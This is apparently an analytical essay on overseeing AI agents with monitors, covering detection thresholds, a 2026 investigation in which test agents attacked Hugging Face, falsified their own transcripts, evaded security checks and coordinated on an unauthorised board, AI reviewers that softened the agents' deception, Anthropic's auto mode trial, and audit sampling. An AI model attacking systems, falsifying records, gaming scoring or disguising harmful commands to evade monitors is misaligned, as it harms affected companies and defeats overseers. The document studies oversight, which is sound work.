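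At the strictest threshold in the table, 19 flags in 20 are right and the queue takes little time, but the monitor misses more than half of the misconduct. The overseer sees the flags, which are nearly all correct, but not the misses. In the joystick experiment, false alarms reduced people's trust in the system when it was silent as well as when it raised an alarm. If the same is true here, removing false alarms could make the overseer more confident in the monitor's clearances just as they become less reliable.

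The first flag an overseer opens has a 95% chance of being right at the strictest threshold and a 3.7% chance at the loosest. If one correct flag is enough to make overseers defer to a monitor, they will do so most often with the strictest monitors, which miss the most misconduct. Reviewers also add pressure for a stricter threshold, because they see the false alarms that waste their time but not the misconduct the monitor misses.

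Ranking transcripts by suspicion score avoids part of the problem. The overseer reads from the top, and the 200 most suspicious transcripts are the same wherever the threshold lies, so a loose setting no longer hides the best leads among thousands of weak ones. In an Anthropic experiment that tested whether its audit could detect three models that committed sabotage, the automated auditor surfaced only one by itself. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. Ranking can't help with misconduct that the monitor scores as harmless, because those transcripts end up near the bottom of the list with nearly everything else.

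## What happened when investigators had to rely on AI reviewers?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders study the records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and how the investigators worked it out. The investigators are unusually frank about how much of the reading they left to AI.

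The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read), and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts alone are as long as roughly 10,000 novels. Three people each reading a novel a day would need about nine years to get through them.

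The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. Copies of the model, often directing further copies, searched the records and picked out a few excerpts for a person to read. The investigators also ran twelve "sweeps", in which the model searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans, and rated the most relevant passages from 1 to 5. Another copy then read the top-rated passages and a random sample of others, and wrote up its conclusions.

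### Why spot checks did not get far

The investigators tried to check the AI reviewers' work by hand, but transcript excerpts made little sense on their own. The agents wrote to each other in shorthand, and a reader had to know which project a message belonged to and what its author had been doing. Checking one sentence in a reviewer's report could require reading a long stretch of transcript.

The reviewers' reports were also hard to use. They ran to well over a thousand pages, were often difficult to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. On their last visit, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps. Those three covered the important topics of large joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks.

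Wijk and colleagues conclude that they "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent in practice". They deferred because they had no time to do anything else, even though they considered the reviewers unreliable. Their experience is therefore poor evidence for the single-check hypothesis, which applies only to cases that an overseer has time to open.

Greenblatt wrote on X that the investigators did their best to check the most important claims by hand, and tried to get the AI reviewers to present their evidence clearly enough for a person to judge. Checking the most important claims puts the effort where a mistake would do the most damage, but it can't show how often the unchecked claims are wrong. The investigators read some randomly chosen passages, but a reviewer had selected most of the passages they read. Reading a selected passage could show them that the reviewer had misdescribed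 it, but not what the reviewer had passed over, just as verifying a monitor's flags reveals little about what the monitor missed.

### Errors that came to light late

Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One reviewer left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators asked a third to look for anything interesting. It made many claims that did not hold up, but it also found some real examples of conflict between agents.

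Omissions were harder to catch. An early sweep for deception missed that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, and the investigators discovered this only during follow-up work on their third visit. They then ran a sweep for falsification, which led them to at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7% of the total. This sweep also missed several cases that the investigators found in other ways, including one involving the agent that had started the message board. The true number is therefore probably higher than 96, but a few misses found by chance can't show how much higher.

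The writer Robin Sloan writes in *Digital pantograph* that a model asked to read documents and answer questions returns answers, whereas a person who reads the documents also comes away with new questions. The falsified transcripts fit this well, because the investigators had no reason to order a sweep for such falsification until they knew it had occurred.

Answers also depended on how the model interpreted the question. One sweep found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and counted some other kinds of tampering. Wijk and colleagues think 20% is too low because the model seems to have interpreted its instructions narrowly.

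The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI reviewers' errors. No human team repeated the work for comparison, so this is an informed impression.

### Summaries that took the agents' side

GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a harmful change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a description that made the change look innocent. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

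The investigators had another reviewer, running on the same model as the first, look at the case again. This second review made the account less accurate. It suggested that the first reviewer might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had obtained approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers approved the job.

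A shared bias like this does more harm than scattered mistakes, which partly cancel out over 1,300 transcripts. If every summary is a little too generous, reading more of them only makes the investigators more confident in the same error. Wijk and colleagues worried that their report might understate how deceptive the agents had been, or exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated they were.

The investigators also could not rule out that the reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deceived them. It had taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents involved, and nearly all the others were copies of an unreleased research model. Cotra told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the investigators didn't believe the model had deceived them but had no way to confirm that it hadn't. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra*, she said their method was "completely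 not robust" to a reviewer that withheld the most worrying material.

The investigators noticed no lies, but that is weak evidence of honesty if their checks would rarely have exposed one. Suppose, for illustration, that the checks had a 10% chance of exposing a dishonest reviewer. Someone who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the reviewer was dishonest should still put it at 47% after the checks found nothing.

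### What 100 random messages showed

The investigators got much firmer answers when they drew a random sample and asked a narrow question about it. On their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They did not know how much of the attack these covered, so they drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and had a reviewer search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one.

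Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewer found the writers of only three. The 95% confidence interval for the true share is 4% to 48%, so even this small sample suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing.

But the reviewer had overlooked some authors. When OpenAI searched more thoroughly, it found six of the 15. That is consistent with a true share anywhere from 16% to 68%, so it no longer rules out a majority. OpenAI then repeated this with 2,000 random messages. About 300 of them very clearly concerned the attack, and OpenAI traced 25% of those, give or take about five percentage points. Allowing for authors the search had missed, the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

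OpenAI collected a broader set of transcripts and invited the investigators back. They drew another 100 messages and had a reviewer trace them through the enlarged set of about 1,300. It found the exact action that had written 93 of the messages, and the investigators believe it identified the responsible agent for another six. One remained untraced. (The report's own breakdown adds up to 101, a slip too small to matter.)

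Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. With one failure in 100, the best estimate is 99%, and the lower limit at 95% confidence is just over 95%. Many transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity, so the investigators estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the activity.

The fuller dataset changed the investigators' understanding of the incident. Greenblatt wrote that until almost the end, they were missing aspects they now consider key. Cotra told Dwarkesh that before the third visit, they couldn't tell how much of the agents' talk of holds and vetoes reflected working coordination and how much was play-acting. Spot checks on the first 285 transcripts could not have measured how much was missing, because even if the reviewers had described every one of those transcripts perfectly,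 the investigators would still have had less than a third of the activity.

The investigators also relied on an AI reviewer for the tracing, but this task left less room for bad judgement. When a reviewer claims to have found the action that wrote a message, a person can compare the two. If the reviewer gives up too early, the error is fairly safe because it makes the dataset look less complete than it is.

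The result still applies only to what the investigators sampled. The agents also communicated in other places, and a sample of authors could not include an agent that read the board without posting. Having a complete set of transcripts also doesn't mean that the reviewers summarised them correctly.

In principle, the investigators could have sampled the summaries as well, by drawing 50 transcripts at random and reading each one in full. At Albergotti's estimate, an average transcript is as long as nearly eight novels, so 50 of them would have kept three people busy for about four months. They could have sampled short passages instead, but would then have lost the context that made passages intelligible. (*Which cases should be audited, and how many?* takes up the theory of such samples.)

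### A large test and a small one

The investigators also had to reconstruct when each action took place, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They started from the moments when an agent saw the real time and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the method, they hid the known times one by one and predicted each from the known times on either side. Over about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes.

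This test was easier than the real task. Known times tend to cluster, so a hidden time usually had close neighbours to predict it from, and the test gave little evidence of how accurate predictions would be in long stretches without known times. The worst prediction was about nine hours off.

The investigators then sampled ten of the known times and ten actions that fell between known times, and asked OpenAI for the correct times. The known times were right to within seconds, and the estimates for the other actions were right to within a few minutes. This checked the method against an outside record, but ten good estimates can't rule out serious errors in as many as a quarter of cases. Wijk and colleagues therefore expect small errors in a large majority of places and errors of hours in some places where known times are sparse.

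### METR's earlier findings on AI judgement

METR had seen similar weaknesses before. Wijk and colleagues cite its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report for the finding that AI agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) summarises the wider pattern. Where progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they are significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at modelling adversaries.

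That summary is about agents in general, but it fits the reviewers well. They were good at tracing a message to its author, where a correct answer is easy to recognise, but bad at deciding which findings mattered and whether an agent was being deceptive. A reviewer can hardly judge deception without modelling an adversary. The auditors that Hall and Thompson tested had a simpler job because they looked only for specified kinds of misconduct.

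### What the investigators could have learned without AI

Wijk and colleagues say that without AI, a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available. In six days, three people reading a novel a day would have covered 18 of Albergotti's 10,000, or about 0.2% of the text. They might have understood those transcripts better than any AI reviewer did, but they could not have followed projects that involved dozens or hundreds of agents.

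Albergotti considers the episode a real-world test of using AI to oversee AI, and says it fell short. That seems right if the goal is an account that people can rely on without checking. But the reviewers did help the investigators piece together the overall story, and Greenblatt thinks they gained a fairly good picture of how the agents reasoned about some important topics, such as helping each other. Changing the reviewers' instructions also improved the results somewhat.

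The investigators made some allowance for the reviewers' weaknesses in their published findings. When a model could not reliably distinguish messages about altering transcripts from messages about tricking the scoring system, they merged the two categories to avoid false precision. They also say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

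Greenblatt expects the problem to get worse. He thinks AI agents' ability to pursue large, harmful projects is growing faster than people's ability to understand what the agents are doing, even with better AI to help. In this incident, the reviewers were about as capable as the agents they reviewed, yet the agents were still not easy to understand. Later incidents may also be harder to investigate, because in this one the agents reasoned in ordinary language and the investigators had no strong reason to expect sabotage from their reviewers.

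## When is it right to defer to a monitor?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack deferred to AI reviewers they considered unreliable because they had no time to do otherwise. Many other overseers could check some of the cases their monitors clear, but don't. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much work the checks would take and what they would reveal.

### The best rate of checking

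In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki defended operators whom other researchers had called complacent. They objected that the label serves to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations). An operator with several instruments can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a machine fails. To prove complacency, a researcher would have to work out the best rate of checking and show that the operator checked less often. Moray added in 2003 that people can also check a reliable machine too often, so that other work suffers.

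Engineers already had ways to calculate such a rate. Thomas Sheridan's 1970 paper *How often supervisor should sample* gives a procedure for deciding how long a supervisor should wait between looks at a process. It uses preposterior analysis, which means working out before each look what the supervisor would do after each possible result, and how much better off they would be. Under this method, a look has value only if it could change what the supervisor does next.

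*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies similar reasoning to a flight simulation in which software handled one of several tasks. The model measures how inefficiently people divide their attention. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, which fits the usual account of complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse. In this model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which can hardly be true in general, since a machine that never fails doesn't need checking.

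### When one sample is enough

The same trade-off arises when a person decides how long to think. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) starts from evidence that people often decide as if they had considered only one or a few possibilities, drawn at random according to how likely they think each one is. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might imagine one plausible pattern of traffic and take whichever route is faster in it. Vul and colleagues called each imagined possibility a sample and asked how many samples a person should draw if each one takes time.

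In the simplest model, one action is right with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. A person draws samples from these probabilities and picks the action that comes up more often. Someone who draws one sample is right with probability p² + (1 − p)². If all values of p are equally likely, this averages 67%, compared with 50% for guessing and 75% for drawing unlimited samples. Drawing three samples raises the average only to 70%.

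Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and acting takes five times as long as drawing a sample. In the time it takes to draw 240 samples, a person who draws one per decision makes 40 decisions and gains about 13 points on average. A person who draws three per decision makes 30 decisions and gains about 12. Vul and colleagues found that with this scoring, drawing one sample per decision is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling.

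If wrong answers carry no penalty and taking a sample takes as long as acting, the best policy is to guess every time. An overseer is in much the same position if their employer counts the cases they close and never traces a miss back to them.

People seem to think harder when more is at stake. Across 25 earlier experiments, Vul and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between how much people could gain from a better decision and how many samples they appeared to use.

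Vul and colleagues' model is the best defence of an overseer who relaxes after one good check, because the first sample brings most of the improvement. The samples in the model are thoughts, whereas a check gathers new evidence, but Vul and colleagues expect similar reasoning to apply to both. They also name two conditions that call for more samples, and both apply to monitoring.

One is that the person will reuse the sample. In the model, each sample informs a single decision, but an overseer who checks a verdict to see whether the monitor is reliable will apply the answer to thousands of other verdicts.

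The other is that a rare outcome would be catastrophic. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, where a person who imagines only one outcome has a five in six chance of not imagining the gun firing. They suggest that people could consider extreme outcomes more often than their probability alone warrants. An overseer who did this would check more of the cases where a miss would do the most damage.

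### Anthropic's trial

Deference is also easier to justify if the person would not have caught the problem anyway. Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and Anthropic compared the results with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

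| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

That decline could come from growing trust, tiredness or habit. It explains only a small part of the failure, because even early in a session testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Most testers were already deferring to the agent, or reading too quickly to notice the danger. Two figures are also too few to tell whether blocking fell sharply after the first harmless prompt, as the single-check hypothesis predicts, or declined gradually.

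The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check on auto mode. They caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably hard for both to catch. Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode's would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

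In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. This contrast may overstate how carefully they read plans, because a user may reject a plan simply to get a different design. Many users no longer answer prompts at all. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. If these users don't defer to a classifier, their commands may run without any check.

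Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user did not explicitly request appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The comparison also leaves out every session the safety systems missed.

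### How far the trial supports deference

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Having no code of their own to lose may have made them careless, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The published results also don't include how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the trial. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, though earlier figures show that auto mode blocks few ordinary actions.

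More importantly, the trial only compared a person approving commands with a classifier approving them. It is good evidence for giving that job to the classifier, but no group of testers audited the classifier, so we don't know whether a person with enough time to investigate a sample of its decisions would find its mistakes.

Outside firms tested the classifier. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

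Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test shows little about how much auto mode added. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If all runs of a scenario tend to have the same result, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 4%, rather than the 0.4% that 720 independent attempts would give.

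The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection.

### The value of one check

A check is worth making if its expected saving exceeds its cost. The expected saving is p × d × L, where p is the probability that a cleared case is bad, d is the probability that the reviewer recognises a bad case, and L is the loss from a miss. In the example week, about one cleared transcript in 2,000 is bad, so p is 0.05%. Suppose that a miss costs $50,000, a reviewer catches 80% of bad cases, and a check costs $20. The expected saving is 0.0005 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $20, so the check breaks even.

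| Reviewer's catch rate | Expected saving per check | Elusion rate at which a $20 check breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $20 | 0.05% |
| 13.6%, the average in Anthropic's trial | $3.40 | 0.29% |
| 5%, the rate after 50 prompts | $1.25 | 0.8% |

Reading all 99,800 cleared transcripts for the whole week would cost about $2 million. A reviewer who caught 80% of the 50 bad ones would find 40 and save about $2 million, while one who caught 13.6% would find about seven and save $340,000. Deferring on most clearances is therefore right unless the overseer has very good reviewers and no better use for the money. Checking a flag is worth far more than checking a clearance if nobody acts on the flag until a person has confirmed it. Three flags in four are correct, so the expected saving is $30,000 per flag checked.

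The lower rows of the table are a little unfair to the testers, who were approving commands, not conducting $20 investigations. At $100 an hour, a five-second look costs about 14 cents, so even a 13.6% catch rate could justify it. The main drawback of permission prompts is probably that they interrupt people and get them into the habit of approving.

The result also depends heavily on L. If a miss would cost $1 million, a careful check saves $400 on average and is well worth its $20 cost. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers or staff depend on. L should include only harm that the check can still prevent, which may be very little when a reviewer reads a transcript days later.

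Overseers can also reduce L. Willison wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. A sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools, partly does this, though Anthropic warns that it needs a lot of maintenance because each new capability must be configured. A miss inside a good sandbox does less harm, so deferring to the monitor is safer there.

### When the failure rate is uncertain

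The calculation assumes that p is known, but a real overseer has to estimate it by checking the cases they would like to skip. If the true rate is 0.05%, a random sample of 6,000 clearances will contain about three misses. Even if the reviewers overlooked nothing, finding three would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01% to 0.15%. At a catch rate of 80%, one check would then be worth between $4 and $58.

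Uncertainty can make checking more worthwhile. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 90% chance that the elusion rate is 0.05% and a 10% chance that it is 0.5%. The average is 0.095%, which makes a check worth $38. An overseer who used only the more likely figure would pay no more than $20 for a check, and so would defer too much.

Misses may also share a cause. If all 50 misses in the example came from one malfunctioning agent, and finding one led the overseer to the rest in time to prevent the harm, the first check would be worth $1,000 on average. But such an agent might appear only once a year, so an overseer could read clean samples for months and conclude that checking was a waste of money.

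Attackers cause some of a monitor's misses deliberately. Willison describes a software package whose instructions tell an agent to download some files, with a tool that secretly steals data, before running the package's tests. The command looks like routine preparation, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could protect against it. An attacker who finds a disguise that works can use it again, so a monitor's record before the attack is a poor guide to how it will do afterwards.

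People who expect checks may also change their behaviour, so p may depend on how often the overseer checks. *A Note on Strategic Sampling in Agencies* analyses this problem for settings where sampling serves mainly to deter misconduct, and shows how to weigh the gains from a larger sample against its cost. Suppose an employee could gain $1,000 by having an agent steal data but would lose $100,000 if the overseer found out. A chance of discovery above 1% should deter them. If reviewers catch 80% of the bad cases they read, reading a random sample of just over 1.25% of the transcripts would be enough. This would cost about $25,000 a week, and the savings would include the losses avoided by deterring thefts, which the value of a single check leaves out. It is much less clear that this would deter an AI agent, which may not care about any penalty the overseer can impose.

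### Deferring on a case and ceasing to audit

A check can also reveal something about the monitor that applies to every other case. But by Sheridan's reasoning, checking one randomly chosen clearance is worth little as a test of the monitor, because the result would probably not change what the overseer does. A well-designed audit could, for instance by showing that the monitor needs repair.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each week that an update makes the monitor unable to recognise data theft, which accounts for 50 of the 150 bad transcripts it normally catches each week. The failure would cause 50 more misses a week, costing $2.5 million, so the expected loss from its first week alone is $25,000. The overseer could test for this failure by planting three data thefts among the week's transcripts, which would cost $1,500 if each took $500 to prepare. If the monitor were still catching its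 usual 75% of such thefts, it would miss all three only about 1.6% of the time, so three misses would be a strong reason to investigate.

In this example the audit is clearly worthwhile, although reading another random clearance only breaks even. Planted cases can reveal only the kinds of failure the overseer thought to test, so some random reading is still necessary. The investigators at OpenAI similarly accepted most summaries unchecked but tested whether their collection of transcripts was complete.

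Stopping audits is riskier than deferring on one case, where the overseer can miss only what is in that case. Without audits, the overseer might never learn that the monitor has changed, and in this example would lose another $2.5 million every week until someone noticed. The only visible sign might be a fall from 200 flags a week to about 150, which could easily be mistaken for better behaviour by the agents.

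## Which cases should be audited, and how many?

An audit can reveal a monitor's misses only if it includes transcripts that the monitor cleared. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this for any filter that decides which items people will see. They also prove that to show there are fewer than m misses among N cleared cases, an auditor has to read at least on the order of N/m of the cases. Simple random sampling comes close to that minimum, and no other plan can do much better unless the auditor assumes something about where the misses are.

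The draw has to be random. Financial auditors sometimes make "haphazard" selections, picking items by hand while trying to avoid bias. The British audit regulator, the FRC, warns that this carries a greater risk of bias than random selection, and it found that some audit teams had recorded haphazard selections as random. An overseer who picks cleared transcripts by hand runs the same risk, and may well avoid the longest ones.

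Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add that the overseer must choose the monitor and the sampling rule before seeing any results. An overseer who uses the misses to adjust the threshold needs a fresh sample to test the adjusted monitor.

### The elusion test in lawsuits

Lawyers have used such random samples for years. Each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, often from a collection of millions. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and lawyers read from the top until few relevant ones turn up. In an elusion test, they then read a random sample of the remaining documents. They multiply the share of the sample that is relevant by the number of remaining documents to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed. Recall is then the number found divided by the sum of the number found and the estimated number missed.

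The estimate is often very imprecise. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives the example of 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them relevant. Lawyers read 1,500 of the 491,500 discarded documents and find ten relevant ones. That suggests a recall of 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 83%, because the estimate of how many relevant documents were discarded depends on only the ten found in the sample.

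The usual sample sizes hide this problem. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) to within two percentage points, which led to "an odd fixation" on that number. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that quoting such margins of error is just a roundabout way of stating a sample size. In the example week, a margin of two percentage points would be about 2,000 misses, but the monitor actually missed only 50.

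Lawyers also often cite a sample of 385, which gives a margin of error of five percentage points. Ahmadia and colleagues explain that to estimate recall, the sample must contain 385 relevant documents, not 385 documents in all. If 0.2% of transcripts are bad, an overseer would have to read about 192,500 random transcripts, nearly twice the week's output, to find 385 bad ones. Bill Dimm, who writes about document review, showed that estimating recall through elusion takes as many checks as estimating it directly, for the same certainty.

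### How the elusion test can mislead

*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 169,000 documents from an Irish lawsuit over a failed insurance company. Ten barristers searched the documents with two programs. For one program, the researchers compared the elusion test with a broader test, in which an independent reader judged random samples of the documents that the barristers had accepted, rejected or never read. The reader did not know the barristers' decisions.

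Six topics had results from both tests. In five of them, the elusion test overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points, at worst giving 91% where the broader test gave 55%. In the sixth, it gave 40% and the broader test gave 54%. Estimates could also change sharply when an independent reader judged the same elusion samples, with one falling from 91% to 40% and another rising from 67% to 93%.

O'Halloran and colleagues want lawyers to stop using the elusion test. Two of them had developed the rival program, which did better in the study, but their stake in the program does not explain why two readings of the same sample disagreed so much. When a sample contains only a few relevant documents, changing a few verdicts can change the estimate a lot.

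The test also misses mistakes that reviewers make before it begins. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which a team of 24 reviewers searched 45,004 documents using ranking software. The elusion test put their recall at 100%, but a random sample of the whole collection put it at 64%. The reviewers had wrongly marked many relevant documents as irrelevant, so they were no longer in the unread pile that the test samples.

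ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example in which recall falls from 76% to 37% once the lawyers also sample the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected. It reports that judges in two large American cases, one about Uber and one about insulin prices, refused to accept an elusion sample alone and ordered samples from all three groups.

AI monitors have the same gap wherever a later filter or a person dismisses flags. In the earlier case, where a second stage discarded 190 of the 200 flags, at least 140 of those discarded were bad, and a sample of cleared transcripts would never include them. Reading 20 discarded flags at random would turn up about 15 bad ones. An audit should therefore sample both the flags that a filter or reviewer dismissed and the transcripts that the monitor cleared.

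### A random draw from the example week

Without a later filter, the only bad transcripts that people don't see are the 50 that the monitor missed, which are among the 99,800 it cleared. An overseer who checks cleared transcripts at random would find one miss per 1,996 checks on average, or about one every seven weeks at 300 checks a week.

Suppose the company requires evidence that the elusion rate is below 0.1%. Finding no misses in 2,995 checks would show this with 95% confidence. The example monitor meets the standard, since its true rate is 0.05%, but it would pass this test only about 22% of the time because 2,995 of its clearances contain 1.5 misses on average. A pass would show only that there were fewer than about 100 misses, which means a recall above 60%.

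A plan can allow for some misses if the sample is larger. Two of the seven audit firms that the FRC reviewed let their teams accept one failure of a control if they test 40 instances instead of 25. For the monitor, accepting one miss would require about 4,740 checks and would raise the chance of passing to 31%. Giving this monitor roughly a three in four chance of passing would take about 17,000 checks, with up to ten misses allowed. Few overseers could do that many checks, so most will have to use information from the monitor itself to decide where to look.

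### Sampling by the monitor's own score

Misses are probably more common among clearances that scored just below the threshold than among those far below it. If the 2,000 highest-scoring clearances hold 40 of the 50 misses, one check in 50 finds a miss there, compared with one in 9,780 among the other 97,800. Financial auditors often target their checks in a similar way. All seven firms in the FRC's review let teams test "key items", such as the largest transactions, before sampling the rest.

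An overseer who reads more of one group than of another can't simply pool the results. Suppose they read 150 of the top 2,000 and 120 of the others, and find three misses, all in the top group. Pooling would give three misses in 270 checks, or about 1,100 misses in the week. The stratified estimator avoids this error by scaling up each group separately:

estimated misses = sum over groups of (cases in the group × misses found ÷ cases checked)

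Each miss found in the top group therefore counts as about 13 misses (2,000/150), and each miss found in the rest would count as 815 (97,800/120). The three misses found, all in the top group, give an estimate of 40.

Pinterest uses a version of this without fixed groups to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that the system has run daily for over a year. It gives each item the weight

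w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views, s is a risk score from another model, and ε is a small constant. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the draw, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The chance p of picking an item on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An overseer could leave out the views and estimate the number of misses as the average of y/p over all the draws, where y is 1 for a miss and 0 for a harmless transcript. Dividing by p removes the distortion that comes from favouring risky items.

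The constant ε gives low-scoring items a chance of being sampled, which matters because the monitor's confident errors are among them. An overseer who sampled only the 2,000 highest-scoring clearances would estimate 40 misses whether the other 97,800 contained ten or a thousand. If an agent had learned to make theft look routine, its transcripts would be among those 97,800.

Misses can also cluster for ordinary reasons. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a language model that labelled job advertisements as remote or not. Its "remote" labels passed a precision check, but it missed many remote jobs. It caught jobs that announced remote work at the top of a short advertisement but missed those that mentioned it once in a long one. A monitor could easily miss a single bad command in a long transcript the same way.

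Finding misses and counting them call for different samples. To find as many as possible, the overseer should use every check on the top group. To estimate the total as precisely as possible, the overseer can follow a standard rule, which makes the number of checks in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results. In the example, that puts only about 22% of the checks in the top group, because there are so many more cases outside it that even a very low error rate among them adds a lot of uncertainty.

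Very unequal weights also make an estimate less precise. Pinterest's dashboards show an effective sample size, which is the square of the summed sampling weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is about 125 for the 270 checks above. But Dobi and colleagues say that when violations are rare, the number of them in the sample matters most. The 270 checks contain about three misses on average, compared with 0.14 in a uniform draw of the same size.

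### Correcting the AI's verdicts

Another approach uses a few human verdicts to correct a large number of AI verdicts. One version is the formula used earlier to estimate the base rate of misconduct from the auditors' flags:

θ = (q − f)/(r − f)

Here θ is the base rate, q the share of cases the AI judge flags, r its recall and f its false positive rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by solving q = rθ + f(1 − θ) for θ. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after two researchers who published it in 1978.

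Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this formula to language models that grade other models' answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers (r = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.3). A model that is right half the time will appear right 60% of the time, and the formula gives the true rate, (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.5. Because r and f must be estimated from a calibration set of cases that people have also judged, Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both.

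The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the calibration set represents real cases. In the example week, the monitor flags 0.2% of transcripts and actually catches 75% of the bad ones. Suppose the overseer measured the monitor's recall on test cases that were too easy, and got 95%. The formula would then give about 158 bad transcripts instead of 200. Since the monitor correctly flagged 150, the overseer would conclude that the monitor had missed about eight bad transcripts instead of 50.

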